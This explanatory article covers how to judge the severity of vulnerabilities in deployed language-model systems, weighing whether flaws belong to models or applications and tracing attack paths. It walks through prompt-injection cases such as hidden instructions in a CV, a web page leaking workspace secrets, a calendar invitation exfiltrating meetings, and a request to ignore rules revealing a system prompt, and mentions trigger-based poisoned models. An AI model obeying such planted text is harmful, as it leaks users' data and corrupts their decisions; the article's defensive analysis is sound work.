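# Judging the severity of vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems that take natural-language input

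## What is a vulnerability in a system that takes instructions in plain language?

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can use to read secret data, to change data or behaviour that should stay the same, or to stop the product from working. These are called breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Judging a vulnerability's severity means working out how much harm it could do, in which installations, and how quickly somebody has to act. Ordinary software has an established routine for this, with public identifiers dating from 1999, a common scoring scale and customs about whom to tell first. AI systems that take natural-language input fit this routine badly. They are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives, and an attack can be a paragraph of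 English.

### The parts of a deployment

The model is only the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. People use a deployment, which is one product or installation that combines a model with its own instructions, data, tools, permissions and users. A small number of models underlie a very large number of products. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that a defect in one model can therefore affect many products, and that each product can add its own openings for attack, for instance by connecting the model to private data.

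One example of a deployment is a small financial assistant. In a standing instruction called the system prompt, the developer has told the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. A user asks for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020, gets an answer, and then asks about operating cash flow. Software around the model searches a store of documents, finds an announcement of the quarter's results and a statement of results to 31 March, and supplies both along with the question. This arrangement, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model answer from material outside its training data.

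The software joins the system prompt, the first question, the first answer, the new question and the two documents into a single input sequence. It normally puts markers between the pieces to show where the user's words stop and a document starts, but the markers are part of the same sequence. The model then continues the sequence.

Suppose the assistant can also send email. The model only produces text in an agreed format, such as a recipient and a message, and ordinary software reads that text and sends the email. The software then adds the result to the end of the model's input as more text, and the model runs again. A deployment that can take actions through tools in this way is an agent. Permissions, the only part that is not text, are the limits that the surrounding software puts on the tools, such as which mailbox and files they can use and whether a person has to approve a message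 before it is sent.

*CWE-1427*, an entry in the catalogue of defect types run by the non-profit MITRE, gives a harmless example of what can happen when a program combines a user's text with its own instructions. The program asks the user for the identifiers of two catalogue entries, inserts them into a prewritten sentence asking for the difference between the two, and sends the sentence to a chatbot. A user types the second identifier and adds a request for a pirate poem about a parrot. The request becomes part of the same prompt as the developer's sentence, so the chatbot explains the two entries and then writes a pirate haiku. MITRE suggests rejecting any input that is not the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits. This works because the program needs only identifiers from the user, but an assistant that summarises email can't use the same fix because it has to accept prose.

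### Five steps for ordinary software

In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC divides vulnerability handling into six phases, adapted from an international standard: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the remedy. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between the people who find vulnerabilities and the vendors who can fix them. Slightly regrouped, the phases become five steps: find, identify, score, disclose and patch. These steps overlap in practice, since the vendor usually learns of the problem before anyone scores it, and the public usually learns of it after the patch exists.

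Researchers find vulnerabilities by, for example, reading source code or feeding a program malformed input until it crashes. The working assumption is that the defect has a location, such as a function that fails to check a length. Most of the widely discussed vulnerabilities do sit in code that somebody wrote and can rewrite, but *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) notes that they can also come from configuration, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment.

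Identifying a vulnerability means giving it a name that other people can use, usually a CVE ID, the public identifier for one vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the record behind each ID must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the vulnerability, and it should list the versions that contain the fix. This assumes a known range of affected versions. When the range is known, people can tell that a system is vulnerable from its version number, without attacking it. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner finds a web server running Apache 2.2.31, a lookup returns CVE-2017-9788, and the administrator knows to upgrade.

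To score a report, an analyst confirms it and ranks it against the others in the queue, often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Analysts normally confirm a report by reproducing it, which assumes that the same input to the same version always causes the same crash. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately and the public later. It assumes that a particular party can fix the flaw and that keeping the details private until then protects people.

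In the last step, the vendor changes the product and the organisations that run it install the change. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves the code in place. A full patch is possible only if the vulnerability has a cause that somebody can remove.

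### Flaws, injections and jailbreaks

Vocabulary varies between professions, and some of the differences affect what gets reported and scored. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting problems in AI products, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers prefer the first word and security professionals the second.

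The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability is more useful here than the broader one, which is too loose for anyone who has to assign a score. Under the CVE definition, a vulnerability is in a particular product, an attacker can exploit it, and exploiting it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness more generally, as a condition that, under certain circumstances, could contribute to introducing vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues order the terms from narrowest to broadest: a specific machine running a vulnerable product, the vulnerability in the product, and the category to which the vulnerability belongs.

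*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In this example, the weakness is the general practice of joining outsiders' text to a developer's instructions with no reliable way to tell them apart. If a particular screening product lets the hidden line change its scores, that product has a vulnerability, because the line compromises the integrity of its output. A safety engineer would call the same thing a hazard. An incident occurs when an unsuitable candidate gets an interview this way.

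The candidate's trick is a prompt injection, in which the model treats untrusted text as instructions. Untrusted text is text that an attacker could have written or altered. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two forms by who the attacker is. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and types the text in. In an indirect one, the attacker is a third party who plants the text in material that the system will process later, such as a web page, an email or a CV, and never interacts with the system directly. The user is then often the victim. This affects severity because the attacker can use access that only the user has.

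A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack by the primary user. To cover it, they add "misuse enablement", the circumvention of restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, to the usual list of attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. Jailbreaking concerns what the model will produce, whereas prompt injection concerns whose instructions it follows. The two can overlap, since an attacker can plant jailbreak text in a document. But a user who jailbreaks a chatbot in a private session may obtain something dangerous without touching anyone's account or data, so a jailbreak, though always a flaw, is only sometimes a vulnerability as the CVE Program defines the term.

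The severity of a given injection depends heavily on the deployment. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual", since the same weakness might produce an offensive sentence in one product and let an attacker run programs in another whose output feeds a code interpreter. Spring and colleagues illustrate the general point with co-author Allen Householder's observation that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until aeroplanes existed. Similarly, connecting a previously isolated model to a mailbox may give it its first email-related vulnerabilities, even though the model itself has not changed.

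### Why the boundary between instructions and data is missing

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page asks for a surname and the program builds its query by pasting the surname into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the line means, and the database will run the altered query. This attack, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly 30 years, and at its worst it lets a stranger copy or rewrite an entire database through a search box.

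Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately as a value. The database engine parses only the query as SQL, so it doesn't execute any SQL in the surname. This protection holds for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test.

A language model has no corresponding stage. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. Write s for the system prompt, u for the user's message and d for a retrieved document. The model computes

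P(next token | s + u + d)

where the plus signs mean only that the texts stand one after another in a single sequence. No separate slot exists for d, so no setting can tell the model to use d as material and never as orders. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

Developers try to restore the boundary between instructions and data. They train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything instruction-like in a document, mark which passages are data, and run detectors over incoming text. David C accepts that some of this helps, and cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder. The remaining disagreement is over how far a learned habit can replace a rule. A model that predicts tokens could still ignore planted instructions nearly always, and David C hedges with "very possible"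 and "a good chance". But such a model would lack the guarantee for all inputs that lets a programmer who has used parameterised queries stop worrying that a surname will be read as part of a command. Without that guarantee, an attacker who can choose the input will look for the exceptions.

David C therefore prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, on this view, "inherently confusable". If a model can call tools, this view implies that anyone rating severity should assume an injection could do the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

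Not everyone separates prompt injection from older injection flaws as the NCSC does. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a comparison that David C calls dangerous. They agree with David C about the mechanism, though, and also hold that current mitigations do not give full protection. MITRE differs more from the NCSC. It classifies prompt injection under command injection, a family of defects that programmers fix by neutralising special characters, and rates sanitising user input as highly effective against it. That rating is fair for input with a rigid format, like the catalogue identifiers in the parrot example, but hard to defend for free prose, where an injected instruction can look like any other sentence and need not contain special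 characters.

### What upsets the five steps

Some prompt injections fit the routine fairly easily. An October 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, part of a public vulnerability database, concerns GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and review code. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert content into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent and potentially cause commands to run in other users' names. The record has a CVE ID, a range of affected versions starting at 19.1, and three fixed releases: 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2. The fault could be recorded and fixed this way because it lay in how GitLab's own code assembled the conversation, and GitLab could change that code. Such records are few. In November 2026, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, showed 29 vulnerabilities under MITRE's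 prompt-injection label. This count is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because MITRE advises that indirect injections and jailbreaks may belong under other labels.

Three properties make a vulnerability harder to define when the fault lies in how the model handles text and no line of application code is plainly wrong.

Untrusted text can enter through anything that is added to the system's input, such as an email, a web page, a shared document, the result of a tool call, or even a part of a page that no human reader can see. Demonstrating an attack through email doesn't show that the defect is in email, and closing that route leaves the others open. Version numbers are also much less useful, because the same release of an assistant can be more exposed at one company than at another. An outsider can reach an assistant connected to a public inbox far more easily than one connected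 only to files that the company's own staff wrote.

An attacker can also reword an attack in endless ways, which is why David C warns against relying on filters that block known bad phrases. Vassilev and colleagues list several kinds of rewording, including synonyms, encodings and translation into less common languages. The text in a bug report is therefore only one of an unknown number that would work, and it is not obvious whether a second text with the same effect is a new vulnerability or the same one. It is also hard to tell when a repair is finished, because a developer can make the reported text fail without changing the underlying behaviour.

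Finally, the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next, because deployed models commonly pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates. For this reason, MITRE tells testers to run the same case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. Failing to reproduce a reported attack is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't work. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, five tries will all fail about 59% of the time (0.9^5). A developer who tries that attack five times after a patch is therefore this likely to see every try fail even if the patch did nothing.

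## Does the flaw belong to the model or to the application built on it?

GitLab could record and fix its prompt injection vulnerability because the fault was in GitLab's own code. Other faults are harder to attribute. If a hidden line in an email makes an assistant forward a private message to a stranger, the application's developer can argue that the model should never have obeyed an email, while the model's developer can argue that the application should not have let a model send messages unsupervised after reading text from strangers.

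Who should be warned depends on whether the flaw is in the application or the model. A flaw in one application affects that application, and its users need an update. A flaw in the model may affect every product that uses it. Suppose 200 products use the same model, and the flaw is found in one of them, an email assistant. A vulnerability record that names only the assistant leaves the developers of the other 199 products uninformed, while a record that names the model alarms the developers of all 200, including those whose products have no access to email or valuable data.

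### The argument for applications and frameworks

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a framework is the general-purpose software that loads and runs it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail that CVE IDs should be assigned to frameworks and applications rather than to models. For any CVE ID proposed for a model, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs in a way that violates a security property. It also asks whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case.

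It reaches this conclusion by examining the known kinds of attack. People can copy a model by sending it many queries, but only if the service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail, such as the model's raw scores for each possible output. They can also get a model to repeat parts of its training data. NVIDIA considers this normal behaviour for a model and leaves the remedy to the surrounding system. In a jailbreak, the model applies its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the input. Some model files run malicious code when someone opens them, because their formats allow them to contain code. Converting the same weights to a safer format removes the danger, so the fault can hardly be in the weights.

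The file-format case is the most convincing of these, because changing one part while keeping the other shows where the fault was. The training-data case is less convincing. One remedy NVIDIA suggests is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can affect the result. Developers normally apply it during training, when the company that later builds an application on the model has no say.

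NVIDIA also compares the model to a database under SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the CVE ID goes to the web application that passed on a stranger's query. The comparison fails because, as David C pointed out, prompts have no counterpart to the parameterised query, so it makes little sense to blame the application's developer for leaving one out. But the developer does control what the model can do after reading the email, and NVIDIA's argument is strong on that point.

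NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training data an attacker has seeded with malicious samples so that they misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. The resulting weights are a specific file that people can track, so an ID might be worthwhile. However, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from will often deal with the problem better.

This exception fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument, because a poisoned model also applies its parameters as trained. Unlike an ID for a jailbroken model, though, an ID for a poisoned one would help users check whether they have the bad file and replace it. Other problems in models could qualify for the same reason. Suppose one release of a model follows instructions planted in documents on 2% of attempts, and the next release does so on 40%. Attackers can inject instructions into any model to some degree,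 but a notice naming the worse release would still help developers avoid it. NVIDIA could fairly reply that anyone who relied on the 2% rate was already exposed.

The CVE Program has been moving slowly towards NVIDIA's position. Its AI working group grew out of a few extra meetings in 2024. In August of that year the group told the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the Program, that vulnerabilities in AI tools were straightforward to handle. It was unsure whether poor output deserves a CVE ID, how to treat a product trained on medical conditions that an organisation then applies to business, and how a record should give the version of a service that changes every day.

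The CVE Program (2025) planned to review the first draft of a playbook on these questions in May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. The draft was delayed, and the CVE Board (2025) then expected it by 7 July. On 1 October the group brought the Board its draft, which covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, among other topics. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Members discussed whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post.

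The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since. At the end of October, the CVE Board listed AI-related vulnerabilities among the subjects its next workshop should cover in more depth. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled discovery in July, but the forum's notes do not mention the playbook. For now, each CVE Numbering Authority must decide for itself how the general rules apply to AI.

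### The argument for tracking what models do

A universal definition of vulnerability leaves out much of what goes wrong in models, such as bias against a group that nobody tested for. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore propose judging each model against its own documentation. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This definition is narrower than Longpre and colleagues' because it depends on what the developer has documented.

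The developer would write the model's intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limits. The intent section contains a mission statement and, where possible, numbers. One of the paper's examples is a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 machines. The scope section lists the problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. For a bare language model, the developer might state there that the model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope.

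A person reporting a flaw submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent. The reporter can appeal a rejection to an independent panel. If the vendor argues that the samples are unrepresentative, the panel can ask for the vendor's own data. Statistics matter because everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting.

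Under this approach, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive model card, with a model from the French company Mistral that other developers are meant to adapt and build into larger systems. They also distinguish a model's card from the card for a whole system. A language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for a system with a hate-speech filter lists it as blocked. Hate speech from that system would then be a flaw in the system. They treat prompt injection the same way. A basic chatbot may not be vulnerable, but a chatbot with access to email or a calendar must have defences.

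Vendors would write the standard by which others judge them, so they could reduce the number of flaws counted against them by promising less. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by giving the panel, rather than the vendor, the final decision, and by including a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the card did not originally cover it. They do not specify how many people are enough.

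Disputes of this kind also arise outside AI. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a vendor that did not regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. The minutes do not connect the case with AI. After mediation, the numbering authority that had raised the dispute published a CVE record itself. The CVE system therefore already allows a record to be published when the vendor disagrees, though it still applies one general definition of a vulnerability to everybody.

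The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) attempts to record problems in models. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities among its public entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases, the latest two from 2025. AVID sorts problems by domain (security, ethics or performance) and by stage of development. One 2025 report describes bias in a small model that rates text as positive or negative. The model rates the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country.

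That report names the model, so anyone who uses the model can look it up. It also shows how much the two schemes differ. The model's card already listed the bias as a known problem, so a vendor could have rejected the report as out of scope under the rules of Cattell and colleagues. AVID is also of limited use for judging severity. Krawczyk and colleagues note that it doesn't cover deployment or operation, and Cattell and colleagues add that it has no procedure for coordinated disclosure or for a vendor's reply. It lists only 40 vulnerabilities, none dated after 2023, which is too few for a general register of model flaws.

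### The argument for looking only at the outcome

A company whose customer list has leaked may not care whether the model or an access check failed. The CVE definition of a vulnerability is based on damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An observer can usually establish that damage occurred without first deciding what the model was "supposed" to do or which part was at fault. The Microsoft bounty rules that Cattell and colleagues describe applied a version of this principle by excluding prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information.

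CVE-2024-3303, an older GitLab case from the GCVE listing, shows how well this can work. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a ticket in which programmers discuss a task or bug. The description gives the harm and the affected GitLab versions, starting at 16.0, and mentions no model, so an administrator only needed to check whether the installed version was in that range.

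The CVE Program also considers likely deployment in one of its newer rules. The rule is part of its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is for AI companies that find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Participants must not assign a CVE ID to a fault that untrusted input could reach only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real-world security relevance.

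Outcomes alone reveal little about how to repair a flaw. In a session summarised in the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), Connor Mullaly of MITRE made the general point that dozens of different weaknesses can have the same impact, while the root cause explains why something happened. Suppose two products leak the same customer list. In one, a programmer forgot to check permissions, and adding the check fixes the leak. In the other, a planted instruction persuaded the model to reveal the list, and blocking that wording leaves countless others that could work. The two leaks may be equally severe today, but the second product is much more likely to leak again. The developer of a third product, in which the same model has not yet had access to anything valuable, would also get no warning from outcomes alone.

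### What organisations do now

OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority for its own products, published its policy on CVE IDs on 20 November. The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which have separate reporting channels. OpenAI will generally assign IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes and will generally not reserve them for problems on its servers.

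This makes some sense, since a CVE ID is most useful to people who have to install an update, and only OpenAI can update its servers. But most people reach OpenAI's models through those servers. If a planted instruction made a hosted assistant leak data, the leak could fall within the policy and still receive no public ID, so developers who had built on the same model would have nothing to look up. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of hosted models often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem after the vendor has fixed it.

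MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427 (*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*), supports both answers. It defines the weakness as a defect in how a product builds its prompts, which makes it a flaw in the application. But its list of ways to introduce the weakness includes model training that fails to account for malicious inputs, as well as application design, configuration and the integration of a model into other software.

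Records under this label nevertheless name products. One from November 2026 traces a fault in DeepSeek-Reasonix to a function called discoverDocs, and upgrading to version 2.53.0 fixes it. Another from the same month concerns OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant could reveal its hidden system prompt when a logged-in user told it to ignore its rules. Many products built on language models probably have the same weakness, but the record attributes it to REMS up to version 1.0.0 because a CVE record has to name a product.

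In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) measured how often AI-related vulnerabilities appear in CVE records. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents, in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it, and ran it on about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system sorted them into records unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain (the software and components used to build AI products), and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on AI itself. It then matched the adversarial records to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

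| Category | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-relevant records concern conventional software faults. This gives NVIDIA's position only limited support, because the CVE list contains only what numbering authorities accept. If they exclude problems with models, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks, few such problems will appear, however common they are. The AI-relevant categories are also small shares of all the records, so their totals are sensitive to classification errors. If the system wrongly flagged 0.5% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records, it would add 630 false ones, nearly as many as the entire adversarial category contains.

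Definitions change the count even more. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, the security company Trend Micro counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs, about three times Maugeri's total. It put only 114 of them under "AI supply chain", its category for package managers, model registries and dependencies. According to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, Trend Micro counted over 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of all CVEs published that year. Neither Maugeri's count nor Trend Micro's is good evidence of how many flaws belong to models.

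### One instruction in two products

Two hypothetical products use the same model. A summariser condenses a user's inbox into a digest. An assistant does the same and can also send email without asking. An attacker emails a user of each product and includes an instruction to forward a confidential message to the attacker's address. The model tries to comply in both products. The assistant sends the message to the attacker. The summariser has no way to send anything, assuming its developer has checked for less obvious routes, so the confidential text is shown only to the user, who already had it.

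Under NVIDIA's view, the assistant should get a CVE ID, not the model. The assistant's developer can then fix the flaw by requiring the user's approval for each message or limiting who can receive one. But this doesn't help the summariser's developer, who may later add a "send" function without knowing that the model obeys instructions in emails.

Under the approach of Cattell and colleagues, the answer depends on what the documentation for the model and the application claims. If the model's card says that the model has no protection against prompt injection, the model has behaved within its stated limits. The flaw is then in the assistant, provided that the assistant's own card says the assistant sends email only at the user's request. If the model's developer instead claims that the model ignores instructions in retrieved documents, an attack that succeeds in two applications with different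 surrounding code is some evidence of a flaw in the model. If the developer claims only that the model ignores 99% of such instructions, two successes prove little, and the reporter would need many more attempts.

Someone who looks only at outcomes would rate the assistant's leak as serious and find no leak in the summariser. They would be right to treat the assistant as more urgent, but not to conclude that the summariser is safe. An instruction that can make the model try to forward a message might also make it omit a payment warning from the digest or invent one, which would damage integrity without any data leaving the product.

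Changing one part at a time would help separate the causes. If the assistant's developer substitutes another model and the instruction fails much more often, the original model contributed to the problem. If the leak stops when the developer keeps the model but removes the assistant's ability to send email, the application contributed as well. Both results could easily hold at once, in which case neither the model nor the application is solely responsible.

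The severity rating should go to the deployment, because the same behaviour by the same model caused a leak in one product and none in the other. The behaviour still needs a separate record of which release of the model was tested, under what conditions, and how often the instruction worked, so that other developers can check their products against it. That record would not need a severity score. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the CVE Program's forum that even an ordinary CVE record establishes only that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first. At present the assistant's developer could get a CVE ID fairly easily, but the summariser's developer would have no comparable place to look up the model.

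## Which deployments does a discovered flaw reach?

A developer who learns that a model obeys instructions in emails still has to find out which products this endangers. A deployment is exposed to the flaw if untrusted text can reach the model and cause harm through it. Exposure analysis means checking each deployment for such paths.

### Tracing a path from attacker to harm

The analysis has five steps:

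1. List the deployments that use the affected model or component.
2. For each deployment, list every route by which untrusted text reaches the model.
3. List what the model can read and what it can do.
4. List the ways in which data can leave or an action can take effect.
5. Check which controls interrupt each path.

A deployment is exposed if at least one unbroken path remains after the fifth step.

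A small company may know every deployment it has. In a large company, employees may have connected assistants to their own mailboxes without telling anyone, so the security team may have to search invoices and network logs to find them all.

Routes into the model are harder to list, because the box where the user types is only the most obvious one. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a method developed at Intel, gives a checklist of what a model's input commonly contains: the user's message, the earlier conversation, added material such as the system prompt and retrieved documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the results those tools return. For each item, an analyst can ask who could have written or altered it. Tool descriptions are easy to forget, but an outside company that maintains a tool may also write its description. An attacker who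 controls that description can't read or replace the rest of the input but can add to it, which is enough for a prompt injection.

The third and fourth steps cover everything the model can reach, including access it doesn't need for its job. Data can leave in the model's reply, in an error message or in a request to a tool. When one agent's output becomes another's input, the analyst also has to follow the path through the second agent.

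Some controls block an attack path, while others only make it harder to use. Software that refuses to send mail outside the company blocks the path through outgoing mail, whatever instructions an attacker plants. A filter that catches most planted instructions can miss a reworded one, but it lowers the risk, and a severity rating should reflect that. Requiring a person's approval falls in between. It works if the person can see exactly what is about to happen and checks it.

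The number of paths for stealing data grows quickly. An assistant with four routes in, three stores of private data and three ways out has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 paths if any combination is possible. A perfect block on one route in still leaves 27, while blocking all three ways out leaves none. Developers who can't secure every route in may therefore do better to concentrate on the ways out.

Most of this work doesn't depend on the particular flaw. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend analysing a product's components once and reusing the results for each new attack. Existing methods tend to start from an attack and re-examine the product every time. An organisation that has already done steps two to five can respond fairly quickly to a new report about its model.

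At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One argued that deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable can take engineers longer than fixing it. This is a good reason to skip the analysis when a patch is available. But a developer whose model obeys planted instructions usually has no patch to install, and needs to know the attack paths to choose which one to block.

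### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison popularised a much shorter test. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns users against combining tools that together give a model access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could leak the data. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

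Google's programming tool Antigravity had all three. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) recounts an attack on it by the security company PromptArmor. The untrusted content was a web page disguised as a guide for programmers, with instructions hidden in tiny type. The page could get the model to gather passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

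The trifecta is useful because people can apply it without drawing a diagram or knowing how the model works, but it only tests for data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files, approve a payment or give its user a false account number doesn't need any data to leave. If a developer removes an assistant's ability to send anything out, the trifecta is no longer complete, but a planted email might still make the assistant empty the inbox.

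Checking for the trifecta can also raise false alarms, because a deployment can have all three capabilities without connecting them. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to read strangers' emails and a second copy to handle private files and send mail. The first copy can pass only one of five fixed labels to the second, such as "invoice" or "complaint", and ordinary software rejects everything else. The deployment as a whole has all three capabilities, but a stranger's instruction can't reach the copy with the private files and can at most make the first copy choose the wrong label.

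Some of the ways data can leave a system are also easy to overlook. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a filter covered one format for web links but missed another.

### One flaw in three products

Suppose tests show that one release of a model often follows instructions planted in material it reads. Three organisations use that release.

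A town library has a public question-answering bot on its website. The bot reads the visitor's question and the library's public pages. Its only tool searches those pages, it keeps no memory between visitors, and its system prompt contains no secrets.

An accountancy firm has an email assistant that reads an employee's mailbox and clients' files. It writes summaries and drafts replies. The employee must approve every outgoing email, but the assistant can create calendar events and invite guests without approval.

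A software company has a coding agent that reads customers' bug reports and edits the company's private code. The agent works in a container (a closed-off computing environment) with no internet connection. A test server with internet access and the keys to a customer database automatically runs every change the agent submits. A programmer later reviews the change before it goes into the product.

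| Deployment | Source of untrusted text | Possible harm | Control on the path | Is the path open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library bot | Visitor's question | The visitor obtains the library's text | The text is already public | No |
| Library bot | Library's web pages | The bot gives other visitors false answers | Only staff can edit the pages | No |
| Email assistant | Incoming email | The assistant emails client files to the attacker | Employee approves each email | No, if the employee checks |
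| Email assistant | Incoming email | The assistant puts client data in an event and invites the attacker | None | Yes |
| Email assistant | Incoming email | A summary gives a false account number for a payment | None | Yes |
| Coding agent | Customer's bug report | The agent sends private code to the attacker from the container | No internet connection | No |
| Coding agent | Customer's bug report | Submitted code sends the database keys to the attacker from the test server | None before the code runs | Yes |
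| Coding agent | Customer's bug report | The agent adds a hidden defect to the product | Programmer reviews the change | No, if the reviewer notices |

The library bot is not exposed, because although a visitor may be able to make it write something foolish, only that visitor will see the result. This depends on details that the library could easily change. If the library let readers post book reviews on the pages that the bot searches, one reader could plant instructions that affect another. The same could happen if the bot saved answers to common questions and showed them to later visitors. If staff asked a second assistant with access to members' records to summarise the bot's conversations, a visitor's question would become untrusted text in a far more sensitive deployment.

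An attacker can exploit the email assistant through the calendar or through its summaries. Requiring approval for any event with an outside guest would block the calendar path. The summary path is harder to close, because the harm occurs when the employee believes what the assistant has written. Showing the original email beside the summary and confirming new account numbers by telephone would both help. The firm should probably deal with the calendar first, since an attacker could use it to take many clients' data at once without relying on an employee's mistake.

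The coding agent is also exposed. Its container holds private code and untrusted bug reports, and the test server provides the outside connection that completes the trifecta. Someone who checked only the container might miss this, because the container itself has no outside connection. Moving the review ahead of the tests would give a person the chance to stop an attack before it reached the server, and removing the database keys from the server would protect the database even if the reviewer missed something.

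In two rows, the verdict depends on a person noticing something suspicious. This is weaker protection than a technical block, and sometimes nothing looks wrong. The Hacker News describes a vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that let a planted instruction alter settings other programs rely on. A user who then approved an ordinary command could unknowingly run the attacker's code. An analyst who counts approval as a control should check what the user sees and whether an attacker can change what an approved command does.

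### Routes that analysts overlook

The accountancy firm's calendar problem resembles a real attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which the security company Miggo disclosed in January 2026. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. Nothing happened until the target asked Gemini an innocent question about the day's schedule. Gemini then read the invitation along with the other events, wrote a summary of the target's private meetings into a new event, and gave the target a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event. Google has since addressed the problem.

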